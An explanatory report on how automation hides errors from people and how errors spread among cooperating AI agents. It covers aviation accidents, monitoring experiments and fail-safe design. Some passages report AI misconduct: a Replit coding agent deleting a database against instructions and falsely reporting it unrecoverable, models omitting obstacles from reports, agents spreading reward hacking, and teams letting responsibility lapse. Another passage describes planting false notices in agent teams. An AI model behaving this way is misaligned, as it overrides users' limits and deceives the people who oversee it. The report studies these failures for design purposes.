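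The last row of the table covers much of what people use language models for. For example, checking a contract summary for omissions means reading the contract, which takes about as long as writing the summary. A second model can read the contract cheaply, and Claude judged that an independent reviewer could have caught the error in 74% of Wang and colleagues' failed runs. But nobody reran those tasks with a reviewer, and a second model may well make the same mistake as the first.

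A check also has to come early enough to prevent harm. In Wang and colleagues' sample, an invented fact typically reached the final output five steps after it first appeared, and a misread observation after eight or nine. A check on each tool result can stop an error before the agent builds on it. A check on the final answer can still withhold that answer, but it cannot recall an email the agent has already sent. If the only check is a customer's complaint, the error is detected only after it has caused harm.

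## Whether people notice errors that automation has corrected or covered

When there is no easy way to check for an error, a person may be the only one who can catch it. Bainbridge and Norman argued, though mainly from examples, that quiet correction leaves that person unaware of the fault until the automation can no longer compensate. Their claim combines two problems. Automation can remove the sign of trouble, as when a controller holds a leaking tank at its normal level. Or the sign can stay visible while people stop looking at it, because the automation usually deals with whatever is wrong. Adding a signal helps with the first problem but may not help with the second.

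### Watching automation that usually works

The classic experiments on inattention are in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched the engine gauges and dealt with most malfunctions. They had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine consistently caught either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions. For the others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes.

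People whose automated routine had constant reliability detected about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82% for people whose routine varied in reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. The routine missed an average of about 28% of malfunctions in both groups, so roughly 19% of all malfunctions went undetected by both the routine and the person when reliability was constant, compared with about 5% when it varied.

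When watching the gauges was their only task, people very efficiently detected the malfunctions that the routine missed, whether or not its reliability varied, so the gauges were readable enough. People with other tasks to do missed the malfunctions because they were busy and had come to expect the routine to handle them.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found complacency about automation in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice did not eliminate it. The review also found that training and instructions did not prevent *automation bias*, in which people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it.

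In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect with AI assistance. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 45%. The radiologists could have checked each wrong suggestion against the image. However, these figures do not measure inattention alone, because a wrong suggestion can also persuade someone who is paying attention.

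### China Airlines flight 006

Cockpit automation can hide a problem and encourage the crew to stop looking for it. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747, was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles north-west of San Francisco. Turbulence made its speed vary, so an automatic system reduced the thrust of all four engines and then increased it again. Three engines responded normally, but the outer engine on the right wing stayed near idle and lost power completely about a minute and a half later.

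With too little thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to roll and turn to the right. The autopilot countered this by turning the control wheel to the left, according to the *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The autopilot could not use the rudder, which pilots normally use against uneven thrust, and it could turn the wheel by only about 22 degrees.

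| Time | Event | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | The right outer engine lags behind the others | About level |
| 10:12:42 | The engine loses power completely | About level |
| 10:14:30 | The captain turns off the automatic altitude hold in order to descend | Passing 20° to the right |
| 10:14:50 | The captain disconnects the autopilot | Past 45° to the right |

For most of this time, the captain had little sign of a control problem. The attitude indicator, which displays the aircraft's bank, showed the wings level or nearly level. The heading changed by only about 4 degrees in almost three minutes. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only sign in the cockpit was the control wheel, which turned 6 to 10 degrees to the left at first and reached 22.9 degrees by the end. Pilots do not routinely look at the wheel, and the captain did not have his hands on it. The NTSB concluded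 that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

Masking cannot explain why the captain missed the bank during the last 20 seconds or so, when the autopilot could no longer hold the wings level. The attitude indicator, right next to the airspeed indicator, showed the growing bank, but he was so intent on the falling airspeed that he noticed the bank only after disconnecting the autopilot. The aircraft then rolled out of control and entered cloud. The pilots thought their attitude indicators had failed, but the NTSB found no support for this and concluded that the pilots were disoriented and did not believe the readings. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

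The crew also made mistakes that had nothing to do with hidden information. The captain's training manual told pilots who lost an engine on autopilot to adjust the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred and then disconnect the autopilot. He did not adjust the rudder and left the autopilot on for 3 minutes and 40 seconds. The flight engineer tried to restart the engine at 41,000 feet, above the 30,000-foot limit for a restart. The NTSB considered fatigue, because it was after 2 a.m. in Taiwan, but decided that it did not explain the captain's errors. The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The same engine had lost thrust on two other flights that week, and both had continued safely.

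An alert for a growing wheel correction, like the one Norman wanted, would have had time to work. If it had been set to go off at 12 degrees, it would probably have sounded during the 108 seconds between the complete loss of power and the captain turning off the altitude hold. It is less certain that he would have responded, since he also missed a 45-degree bank on one of his main instruments.

### Comair flight 3272

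Automation may have hidden the best early sign of danger before Comair flight 3272 crashed near Monroe, Michigan, on 9 January 1997. The plane, an Embraer EMB-120 turboprop, was approaching Detroit, and all 29 people on board died, according to the FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*.

According to the NTSB's *Comair Findings*, a thin, rough layer of ice probably built up on the wings as the aircraft descended from 7,000 to 4,000 feet, and the pilots may not have been able to see it. The autopilot was flying a series of descents, turns and speed reductions, which made the gradual loss of performance harder to notice. During a left turn, the ice tended to roll the aircraft too far left, so holding the correct bank angle took increasing force to the right on the control wheel. The autopilot supplied that force. The NTSB judged that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt it and responded, for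 example by increasing speed.

Other warnings were missing or inadequate. The stall warning system did not allow for ice, which makes a wing stall sooner. Nothing in the cockpit alerted the crew when the aircraft first banked more steeply than the autopilot was allowed to command. The autopilot then disconnected automatically, and the pilots suddenly had to control an aircraft that was already in trouble. The NTSB found that the autopilot and its disconnect warning had worked as designed.

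The official probable cause cites three failures by the FAA and does not mention the autopilot. The FAA had not set adequate certification standards for flight in ice, ensured that airlines used an approved de-icing procedure, or required adequate minimum speeds. The crew contributed by flying at 150 knots in icing conditions without extending the flaps, and Comair by giving its pilots unclear guidance on minimum speeds. The pilots had also not turned on the de-icing boots, which break ice off the wings, but Comair's procedures did not call for them until pilots could see significant ice. The autopilot probably deprived the crew of a chance to notice the danger, though it did not create it.

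The NTSB concluded that pilots should disconnect the autopilot whenever they fly in icing conditions, so that they can feel the effect of the ice, which the autopilot otherwise masks. This gives the crew more work. AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009) describes another remedy, a system that disconnects the autopilot before it can pull the nose up far enough to stall the aircraft. The FAA required operators of one aircraft type, the Mitsubishi MU-2, to install it. An automatic disconnect helps only if it leaves the pilot enough time and speed to recover, and the one on flight 3272 did not.

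In both accidents, the NTSB judged what the pilots would have noticed without the autopilot. Its judgements are plausible and fit the experiments, but nobody can rerun the flights to check them.

### A model that recovers from mistakes

A language model's ability to recover from small mistakes can make faults in the computers that run it harder to detect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025:

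- A routing error sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model from 5 August. A routine change on 29 August made this worse, and the figure reached 16% in the worst hour two days later.
- A wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, sometimes made the system drop the most probable next *token*, a word or piece of a word.

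Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints grew more frequent and persistent. Its own tests had not detected the problem, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes."

A model's ability to recover from errors could hide a widespread bug from people who look only at its test score. Suppose a model normally passes 80% of a test with 1,000 tasks. Chance alone typically moves the result by about 13 tasks. If a bug affected 0.8% of tasks, the model could lose only six or seven passes, too few to notice even if the model never recovered. If a bug affected 16% of tasks, the model could lose 128 passes, which would be obvious. But if the model recovered on 90% of the affected tasks, it would lose only about 13 passes,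 and the drop would look like chance.

Anthropic does not report how often Claude recovered, so the size of the effect is unknown. Other obstacles the company named were noisy tests, bugs whose symptoms differed across platforms, and privacy rules that limited engineers' access to conversations users had not reported. Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. This would help with the routing error, because a test can detect that error only if it passes through the faulty route.

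A human fix also masked one of the bugs. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. This exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which the workaround had been "inadvertently masking". If the workaround had logged each time it changed a result, the engineers would probably have had evidence that it was still needed. Anthropic then switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

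### Twenty-two silent incidents

In a much smaller system, people also noticed problems before the automated checks did. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyses 22 incidents that occurred between April and June 2026 in a personal assistant that Wu operates. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as preparing daily digests, and sends the results to a user through messaging apps. In each incident, the system failed for a time while every automated indicator looked normal.

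The failures went undetected for 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the output discovered about 70% of them, for example because a digest seemed shallow or had not arrived. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks, nearly all of which passed during most of the incidents.

The longest failure, in a backup to an external disk, continued for 60 days. The operating system was blocking both access to the disk and the tools Wu used to investigate. The tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal, and the failure continued until the operating system's own log showed the blocked access.

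In four incidents, the system turned an error or other misleading input into a false story. The most striking one began with a single malformed character:

1. A nightly job asked a language model to extract points of interest from about 290 notes. A later step would look for patterns across them.
2. The malformed character cut one request short, so the server rejected it and returned an error message.
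3. The job's logging code wrote the error to the same channel as the model's results, and the job saved it as if it were one of them.
4. The model in the later step received error messages where it should have received points from the notes. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened.
5. The system sent this analysis to the user as part of a routine digest.

Nothing corrected the error. Each component did its usual job, and the last one turned an error message into fluent prose. Wu calls this *fail-plausible* behaviour. A conventional program would probably have crashed or displayed the error text, and the user could have recognised either as a fault. The most important repair was a change of a few characters that sent log messages through a separate channel.

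Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks already in place could not have fully caught any of them, although they could have given partial warning of two. In most cases, nobody had thought to check for that type of problem until it happened, so more checks of the same kinds would not have helped much. Checks that Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the incidents.

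The evidence comes from one system with one human operator. Wu classified the incidents with the help of Claude, which had also helped build the system and write the incident reports, and no independent reviewer checked the results. The percentages are therefore rough. The sample also leaves out failures that the tests caught early, which makes the tests look worse, and failures that nobody has yet discovered, which makes people look better. The 70% figure is the share of discovered silent failures that a person noticed, so it doesn't show that people notice most silent failures.

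### When the report is false

In *false reporting*, unlike in masking, the user gets a wrong result or none, while the system reports that all is well or leaves out what went wrong. The two can look the same to the user, who receives a reassuring message either way.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to his public posts, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to make any changes without permission. It then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, its false report could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. Lemkin also reported that the agent had earlier covered up bugs with invented data and false test results. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company said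 it would separate development databases from live ones.

The problem persists in newer models. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. One reason was that the model sometimes did not accurately report what it had or had not done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex* reports that the increase appeared in two tests. In one example, the file that the model was supposed to edit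 was missing. An increase over an earlier model does not measure how common the omissions are in everyday use.

OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, have reduced the omissions. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, an instruction to report missing data only slightly reduced fabricated answers. This may be because many of their agents had no evidence that data were missing, whereas in OpenAI's tests the model had evidence of the obstacles.

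A harness can also report obstacles without relying on the model. It receives the error when an agent tries to open a missing file, so it could add a list of every unresolved tool error to the agent's final report. The user would learn about the missing file even if the agent did not mention it. Such a list would not have exposed a false claim that data could not be restored, because an agent can make that claim without calling a tool.

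Ordinary code can also produce false reports. In one of Wu's incidents, a weekly review job lost access to its language model and fell back on a simple program that copied leftover headings into the review. The job's status file still recorded that a model had written the text, because the code wrote that line every time. The output looked plausible enough that nobody noticed the problem for weeks.

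### Alarms that nobody acts on

People can also miss errors that are reported accurately, because they ignore alarms as well as gauges. *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley, identifies false alarms as a common reason people neglect automated systems. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the problem is, so most of the alarms can be false. If faults were rare, this would also be true of the judge model in Dip and colleagues' experiment.

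A correct alarm can also contain too little information to act on. Wu's evening digest failed on two consecutive days with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". It failed because other jobs had used up the backup model's free quota during the day. The provider's response included this explanation, but three layers of software each passed on less of it, and the person received only the general error code.

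Recording a problem does not ensure that anyone notices it. Another component in Wu's system could not find a file it needed and switched to a simpler mode for five days. It logged the switch, which technically satisfied the rule that a system should report what it masks, but nobody read the log. During a nine-hour outage of the whole system, a filter meant to prevent disturbances at night suppressed alerts on both channels, including the emergency channel.

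Dip and colleagues found that AI agents also ignore warnings, so replacing the human reader with a model does not necessarily solve the problem.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested two displays for in-flight icing with 27 airline pilots in a simulator. A *status display* showed pilots where ice was affecting the aircraft, and a *command display* told them what to do about it. Both displays helped pilots handle the icing when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no display, especially if it came as a command. Pilots can more easily compare a description of the problem with what they see and feel. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to report "two of the five source files were missing" instead of "review recommended".

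Parasuraman and Riley also list the prominence of the automation's status indicators among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. The control wheel on flight 006 was a very poor indicator by this standard. But a more prominent signal still competes for attention with a person's other tasks. The simulator experiments suggest that the most effective change may be to give people time when monitoring is their only job.

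Wu does this for half an hour each week by reading the assistant's output as a user would, with no programming allowed. Wu continued to find more problems in these sessions than the automated checks did. Wu also has a language model review the previous day's output. It has found real faults, including a fabrication and two bugs in its own code, but it once reported that a complete text had been cut short.

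## How far errors spread among cooperating AI agents

In many systems, an agent's output goes first to another agent. Suppose three agents prepare a report for a shop owner. The first looks up the revenue and writes, "About $32,000, though the table may be incomplete." The second needs a number to calculate the profit margin, so it uses 32,000 and leaves out the caveat. The third receives only the margin and recommends closing the shop, without knowing that the revenue table may be incomplete.

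Wang and colleagues found this path in their failed runs, which all involved teams of agents. An error typically took five steps to reach the visible failure, most often going from one agent's belief to a message and then to another agent's action. In 14 of the 95 runs, an agent only expressed uncertainty, for example by writing "please verify", and nobody acted on it. In 13 runs, the error occurred before the team started, in 10 of them because the managing agent passed on a garbled or different task.

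A *containment boundary* between agents is a point where something checks an output before other agents can use it. Permissions and isolation do not provide one, because agents can spread a false statement in messages they are allowed to send.

### A model of how a false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues model the process much like an infection in *From Spark to Fire* (2026). In each round, an agent that has adopted a false claim convinces each agent that reads its messages with probability β. An agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ. If agent i holds the claim with probability sᵢ now, then in the next round it holds it with probability

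(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)],

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The square bracket is the chance that at least one of them convinces it.

While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if βρ > δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how densely the agents are connected. If each of n agents reads all the others, ρ is n − 1. For such groups, Xie and colleagues' best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With these values, one mistaken agent in a group of five would convince 4 × 0.37 = 1.48 others on average in the first round. After two rounds, each of the others would have a 73% chance of holding the claim.

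With these numbers, correcting agents after they adopt the claim would not be enough to stop it from spreading at first, even if every agent dropped it after one round (δ = 1), because 1.48 is greater than 1. If a check cut β to 0.05 and agents also dropped the claim 30% of the time (δ = 0.3), the claim would die out, because 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 is less than 0.3. This is a good reason to check messages before other agents read them.

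The rule is less useful for a one-way chain, where ρ is zero but a claim can still reach the last agent. With the β of 0.92 fitted for layered teams, a claim would have a 72% chance of passing through four handoffs.

### Planted errors

Xie and colleagues measured the spread by putting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions in six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. In five of them, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer. In the two frameworks built around a coordinator, an error that started with the coordinator reached the whole team, while one that started with a worker reached only 9.7% of the team in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

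Ordinary mistakes probably spread less easily than the notice did, because the notice was in the agents' instructions, which developers train them to follow. When the researchers instead inserted a false claim into a message with nothing to support it, the claim rarely reached the final result, although it did in 46.7% of runs for one combination of framework and task. Adding a phrase such as "per company policy" raised the rate to between 85% and 100% in five frameworks and between 32% and 52% in the sixth. Dropping a caveat such as "the table may be incomplete" during a handoff could have a similar but weaker effect, but the researchers didn't test this.

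Xie and colleagues then added a check between the agents. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If a new claim contradicts a confirmed one, the check blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the evidence. Depending on the setting, it either looks up uncertain claims or forwards them with a warning label.

| Protection | Final result free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result |
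|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| A filter judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| Claim-by-claim check, lightest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Claim-by-claim check, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |

The filter kept out most false claims but usually left the team without a usable result. The claim-by-claim check barely helped without blocking, when only 3.1% of final results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no protection. This fits Dip and colleagues' finding that agents report a bad count even after a warning. The check could also consult a knowledge base that the researchers had built, so the results apply best to claims that someone can look up.

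### What "error amplification" measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. It tested 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, with the same total computing budget for each structure. Its best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central coordinator.

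| Structure | Error amplification | Tasks completed | Error rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate as peers | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus peer messages | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The amplification figure estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in records of the runs. A value of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers; the last column, calculated from the completion rates, rules that out. For each structure, the researchers applied a single value to every model and benchmark.

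The figure for independent agents cannot measure how errors spread between agents either, because those agents never exchanged messages. A final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Their poor results therefore reflect the lack of a check more than the spread of errors.

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict performance. It explained about 37% of the variance in combinations held out from the fit. Amplification had no significant effect of its own once the model included the other measures of coordination (p = 0.658), but it interacted with how well a single agent performed.

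The breakdown of errors by type is better evidence for using a coordinator. Agents with a coordinator lost track of earlier information at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 24.1% for agents working independently. But coordination used part of the fixed budget. On financial research, which divides easily into separate questions, teams with a coordinator completed 63% of tasks and single agents completed 35%. In a crafting game where each step depends on the last, the figures were 28% for the teams and 57% for single agents.

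### When a coordinator helps and when it fails

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) deliberately made some agents introduce mistakes. A hierarchy in which one agent oversaw others working as peers lost about 5% of its accuracy, while a simple chain lost about 24%. Letting agents challenge each other and adding an independent inspector recovered up to 96% of the lost performance.

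Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, seem to have found the opposite. They ran teams more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks and interfered with the messages between agents, for example by delaying, damaging or dropping them. Under these faults, flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchies.

Nearly all of the flat teams' advantage appeared when faults affected the last handoff, where evidence passes to the agent that verifies the result or makes the decision. When that message went missing, the flat teams' success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the other teams'. When the fault affected an earlier request or observation, the difference was below one point. A test with fewer faults at the last handoff would therefore have produced a much smaller gap.

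The two studies introduced different faults. Huang and colleagues' faulty agents sent wrong content, which an overseer can recognise and reject. Zhou and colleagues mostly removed information, and a checker cannot approve evidence it never received. In the flat teams, the evidence could often arrive by another route. Zhou and colleagues' method for recovering evidence also worked only while some route remained unaffected.

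An extra route between agents makes both needed facts and false claims more likely to arrive. Suppose each route loses a message 5% of the time, and an agent accepts a false claim 10% of the times it receives one. A second, independent route cuts the chance of losing the message from 5% to 0.25%, but it also raises the chance of accepting the false claim from 10% to 19%, unless something checks both routes.

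A coordinator is therefore a good place for a check that can stop workers' mistakes, but it is also a single point of failure because its own mistakes reach all the other agents, as in Xie and colleagues' test. A designer could keep the check and add a second route for the evidence, so that losing one message does not end the task.

Damaged messages can also go unnoticed. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 20.7% of the failures with complete records showed no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, for the same reason that receiving half a table is so dangerous for a single agent.

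### Omissions that pass through every role

Some errors spread because a requirement is omitted at the start and never restored. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,030 attempts by seven agent frameworks to write or repair security-sensitive code. It confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the code passed the available functional checks but had a security weakness.

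In one case, a program had to open files that users named. The planning agent divided the work into reading the file and formatting the response, but omitted the requirement to restrict users to a safe folder. The engineering agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent approved the program after checking that it matched the plan. Although both later agents did their assigned jobs, the program would have let a user read files elsewhere on the machine.

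Of the 115 silent failures in multi-agent frameworks, 87 began in planning or design and then got past a reviewer. Bai and colleagues suggest that handoffs are better at preserving what a program should do than what it must prevent. The sample cannot show how often reviewers catch such problems, because a problem caught and fixed would not have become a silent failure.

Omissions also occur without handoffs. They made up 51% of the silent failures in single-agent frameworks, compared with 47% in multi-agent ones. Multi-agent frameworks had more silent failures overall, in roughly 19% of attempts compared with 12% for single-agent ones. Much of that difference came from new weaknesses that agents introduced, many of them in the extra configuration files that two of the frameworks produce. All seven frameworks used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, which may explain why different frameworks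 often failed in the same way on the same task.

### Diffusion of responsibility

People in groups are less likely to deal with a problem when they think somebody else might. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this *diffusion of responsibility* among AI agents by checking whether agents that would prevent a harm when alone fail to prevent it in a team.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which the task described as fatal if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. Staying within $1,000 would mean treating at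 most 14 patients and missing at least half the cases, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

One experiment compared a single agent that did a whole job with a team in which a manager divided the job among eight programming agents that could not message each other. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a good result on one task does not reliably predict a good result on another.

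Responsibility could lapse at two stages. Agents that wrote separate modules might never run the finished program on patient data, so none of them would discover the missed cases. An agent that did discover them might still ignore them, explain them away or treat them as another agent's job. Srinivasan and colleagues found that such behaviour accounted for a substantial part of the gap. It is partly a side effect of training agents to stay within their instructions, which is useful in itself.

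Reviewing each programmer's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked for three of the five models. On the sepsis task, only a safety lead combined with a written safety specification from the manager worked reliably. The lead probably did better than the reviewers because it was responsible for the finished program and could repair it, while they could only approve or return one piece.

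The comparison treats the single agent's choice as correct. That is reasonable when a missed case is fatal, but in tasks without such a clear priority, a difference between the team's choice and the single agent's would not show that the team was wrong.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also copy each other's misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. The instructions forbade agents from cheating by writing code to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed it, or report the fault.

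When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no one to copy. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. Without this test, a researcher comparing teams with single agents would have attributed the effect of the wording to teamwork.

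Copying did matter later. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Rejecting the cheat gave little protection. The usual boundary, a check on submissions, can keep bad code out of the product, but other agents can still learn how to cheat from the shared record. A harness could keep rejected submissions out of the record, or show only the reason for the rejection. Either change would also deprive honest agents of examples of what to avoid, so it needs testing.

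### Separating structure from checking

None of these studies varied structure and checking independently. A team with a coordinator usually differs from a flat team both in who talks to whom and in whether anyone checks the work. Xie and colleagues came closest by adding the same check to three frameworks with different structures. At the check's strictest setting, 85% to 100% of final results were free of the "company policy" claims in all three frameworks, so checking seems to have mattered more than structure. But frameworks also differ in their prompts and code, and without protection, the two built around a coordinator had very different infection rates.

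Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave the same questions to teams of debating agents that differed in only one respect. Increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Organizing the agents in a hierarchy made the group change its answer less often but did not reduce failures. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

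Pitre and colleagues also found reasoning errors in 35% of both successful and failed debates, but a wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones. Some difference is inevitable, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has by definition not recovered, but the gap suggests that stopping the group from settling on a mistake is more important than preventing every first mistake.

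A direct test would run each of three team structures (a chain, a coordinator with workers, and peers that all read each other's messages) with each of three levels of checking (none, a warning, and blocking). Every team would use the same model, tasks, tools and token budget. The same checker would inspect every message, with access to the same evidence. In the runs without checking, the coordinator would only forward messages, to separate the effect of its position in the network from the effect of its judgement.

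The researchers would either insert a false claim or withhold a message, at the centre of the team or at its edge. They would record how many agents relied on the error, whether the final answer was wrong, whether anything raised an alarm, and how many correct messages the checker blocked. The full design has 36 combinations. Reliably distinguishing a 30% failure rate from a 20% one takes about 290 runs per combination, or about 10,400 in total, roughly a third of what Zhou and colleagues ran.

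If blocking reduced the damage from false claims by about the same amount in every structure, designers could choose a structure for speed and cost and add blocking separately. If blocking worked much better at a coordinator, designers would also have to consider the coordinator's position, and a backup coordinator would be worth the expense.

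## Whether there is a safe state to stop in

Blocking a doubtful message or halting a faulty machine makes sense only if waiting does little harm. A parked train can wait safely because it needs nothing from its controller to stay where it is. A moving train can brake to a halt while signals hold other trains back, and its brakes apply automatically if the brake pipe loses air pressure. An aircraft in flight must keep moving under control to stay up, and its nearest safe state is stopped on a runway that may be hours away.

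The train therefore suits fail-safe design, which stops service to reach the safe state. The aircraft needs fail-operational design, in which enough of the system survives a fault to finish the flight. This costs more, because a fail-safe system needs only a working detector and brake, while a fail-operational one needs components that can still do the job after a fault. The same machine can move between these categories, since the crew of an aircraft still at the gate can respond to a fault by refusing to take off.

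### Cars and the minimal risk condition

A car can stop within seconds, but its safety depends heavily on where it stops. Engineers of automated vehicles call the target state a *minimal risk condition*, which the standards body SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot or should not complete its trip. The risk is minimal only compared with the alternatives. A quiet kerb is better than a traffic lane, but a car that has lost its sensors may have to stop in the lane because it can't find the kerb. Reaching the kerb takes perhaps 15 seconds of steering and braking, so a fail-safe car must remain fail-operational for that long.

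Moving to a safer place to stop can itself cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually shut down, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). When a car has just hit something it cannot identify, staying put is usually less risky than moving, even in the middle of a lane.

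### A backup that stopped for the same reason

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds into its launch sequence, after two healthy computers switched themselves off. They were in the rocket's active and backup inertial reference units, which were identical and measured its orientation and movement. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the shutdown to a single calculation. The software tried to convert a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, whose maximum is 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly, and on Ariane 5 the number was too big.

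The specification required a unit to report any such error, store the details and shut down its processor. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed one 72-millisecond cycle later. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern. The main computer interpreted it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket veered off course.

The Board blamed a habit of planning only for random hardware faults. If one unit's hardware breaks, the other is almost certainly fine, so the broken one can shut down with very little harm. But when a software fault that both units share shuts down one, it will almost certainly shut down the other too. Restarting was not a practical remedy, because a unit cannot easily recalculate the rocket's orientation in flight.

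The Board suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates. Those estimates would probably have been good, since the failed calculation was needed only to align the unit before lift-off. Continuing after every error would be a bad general rule, because a unit with broken hardware might send nonsense while a good one stood ready. A more selective rule would let a unit shut down only while its partner is still working. If the partner has already failed, shutting down would lose the rocket, so continuing adds little risk.

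### Handing control to people

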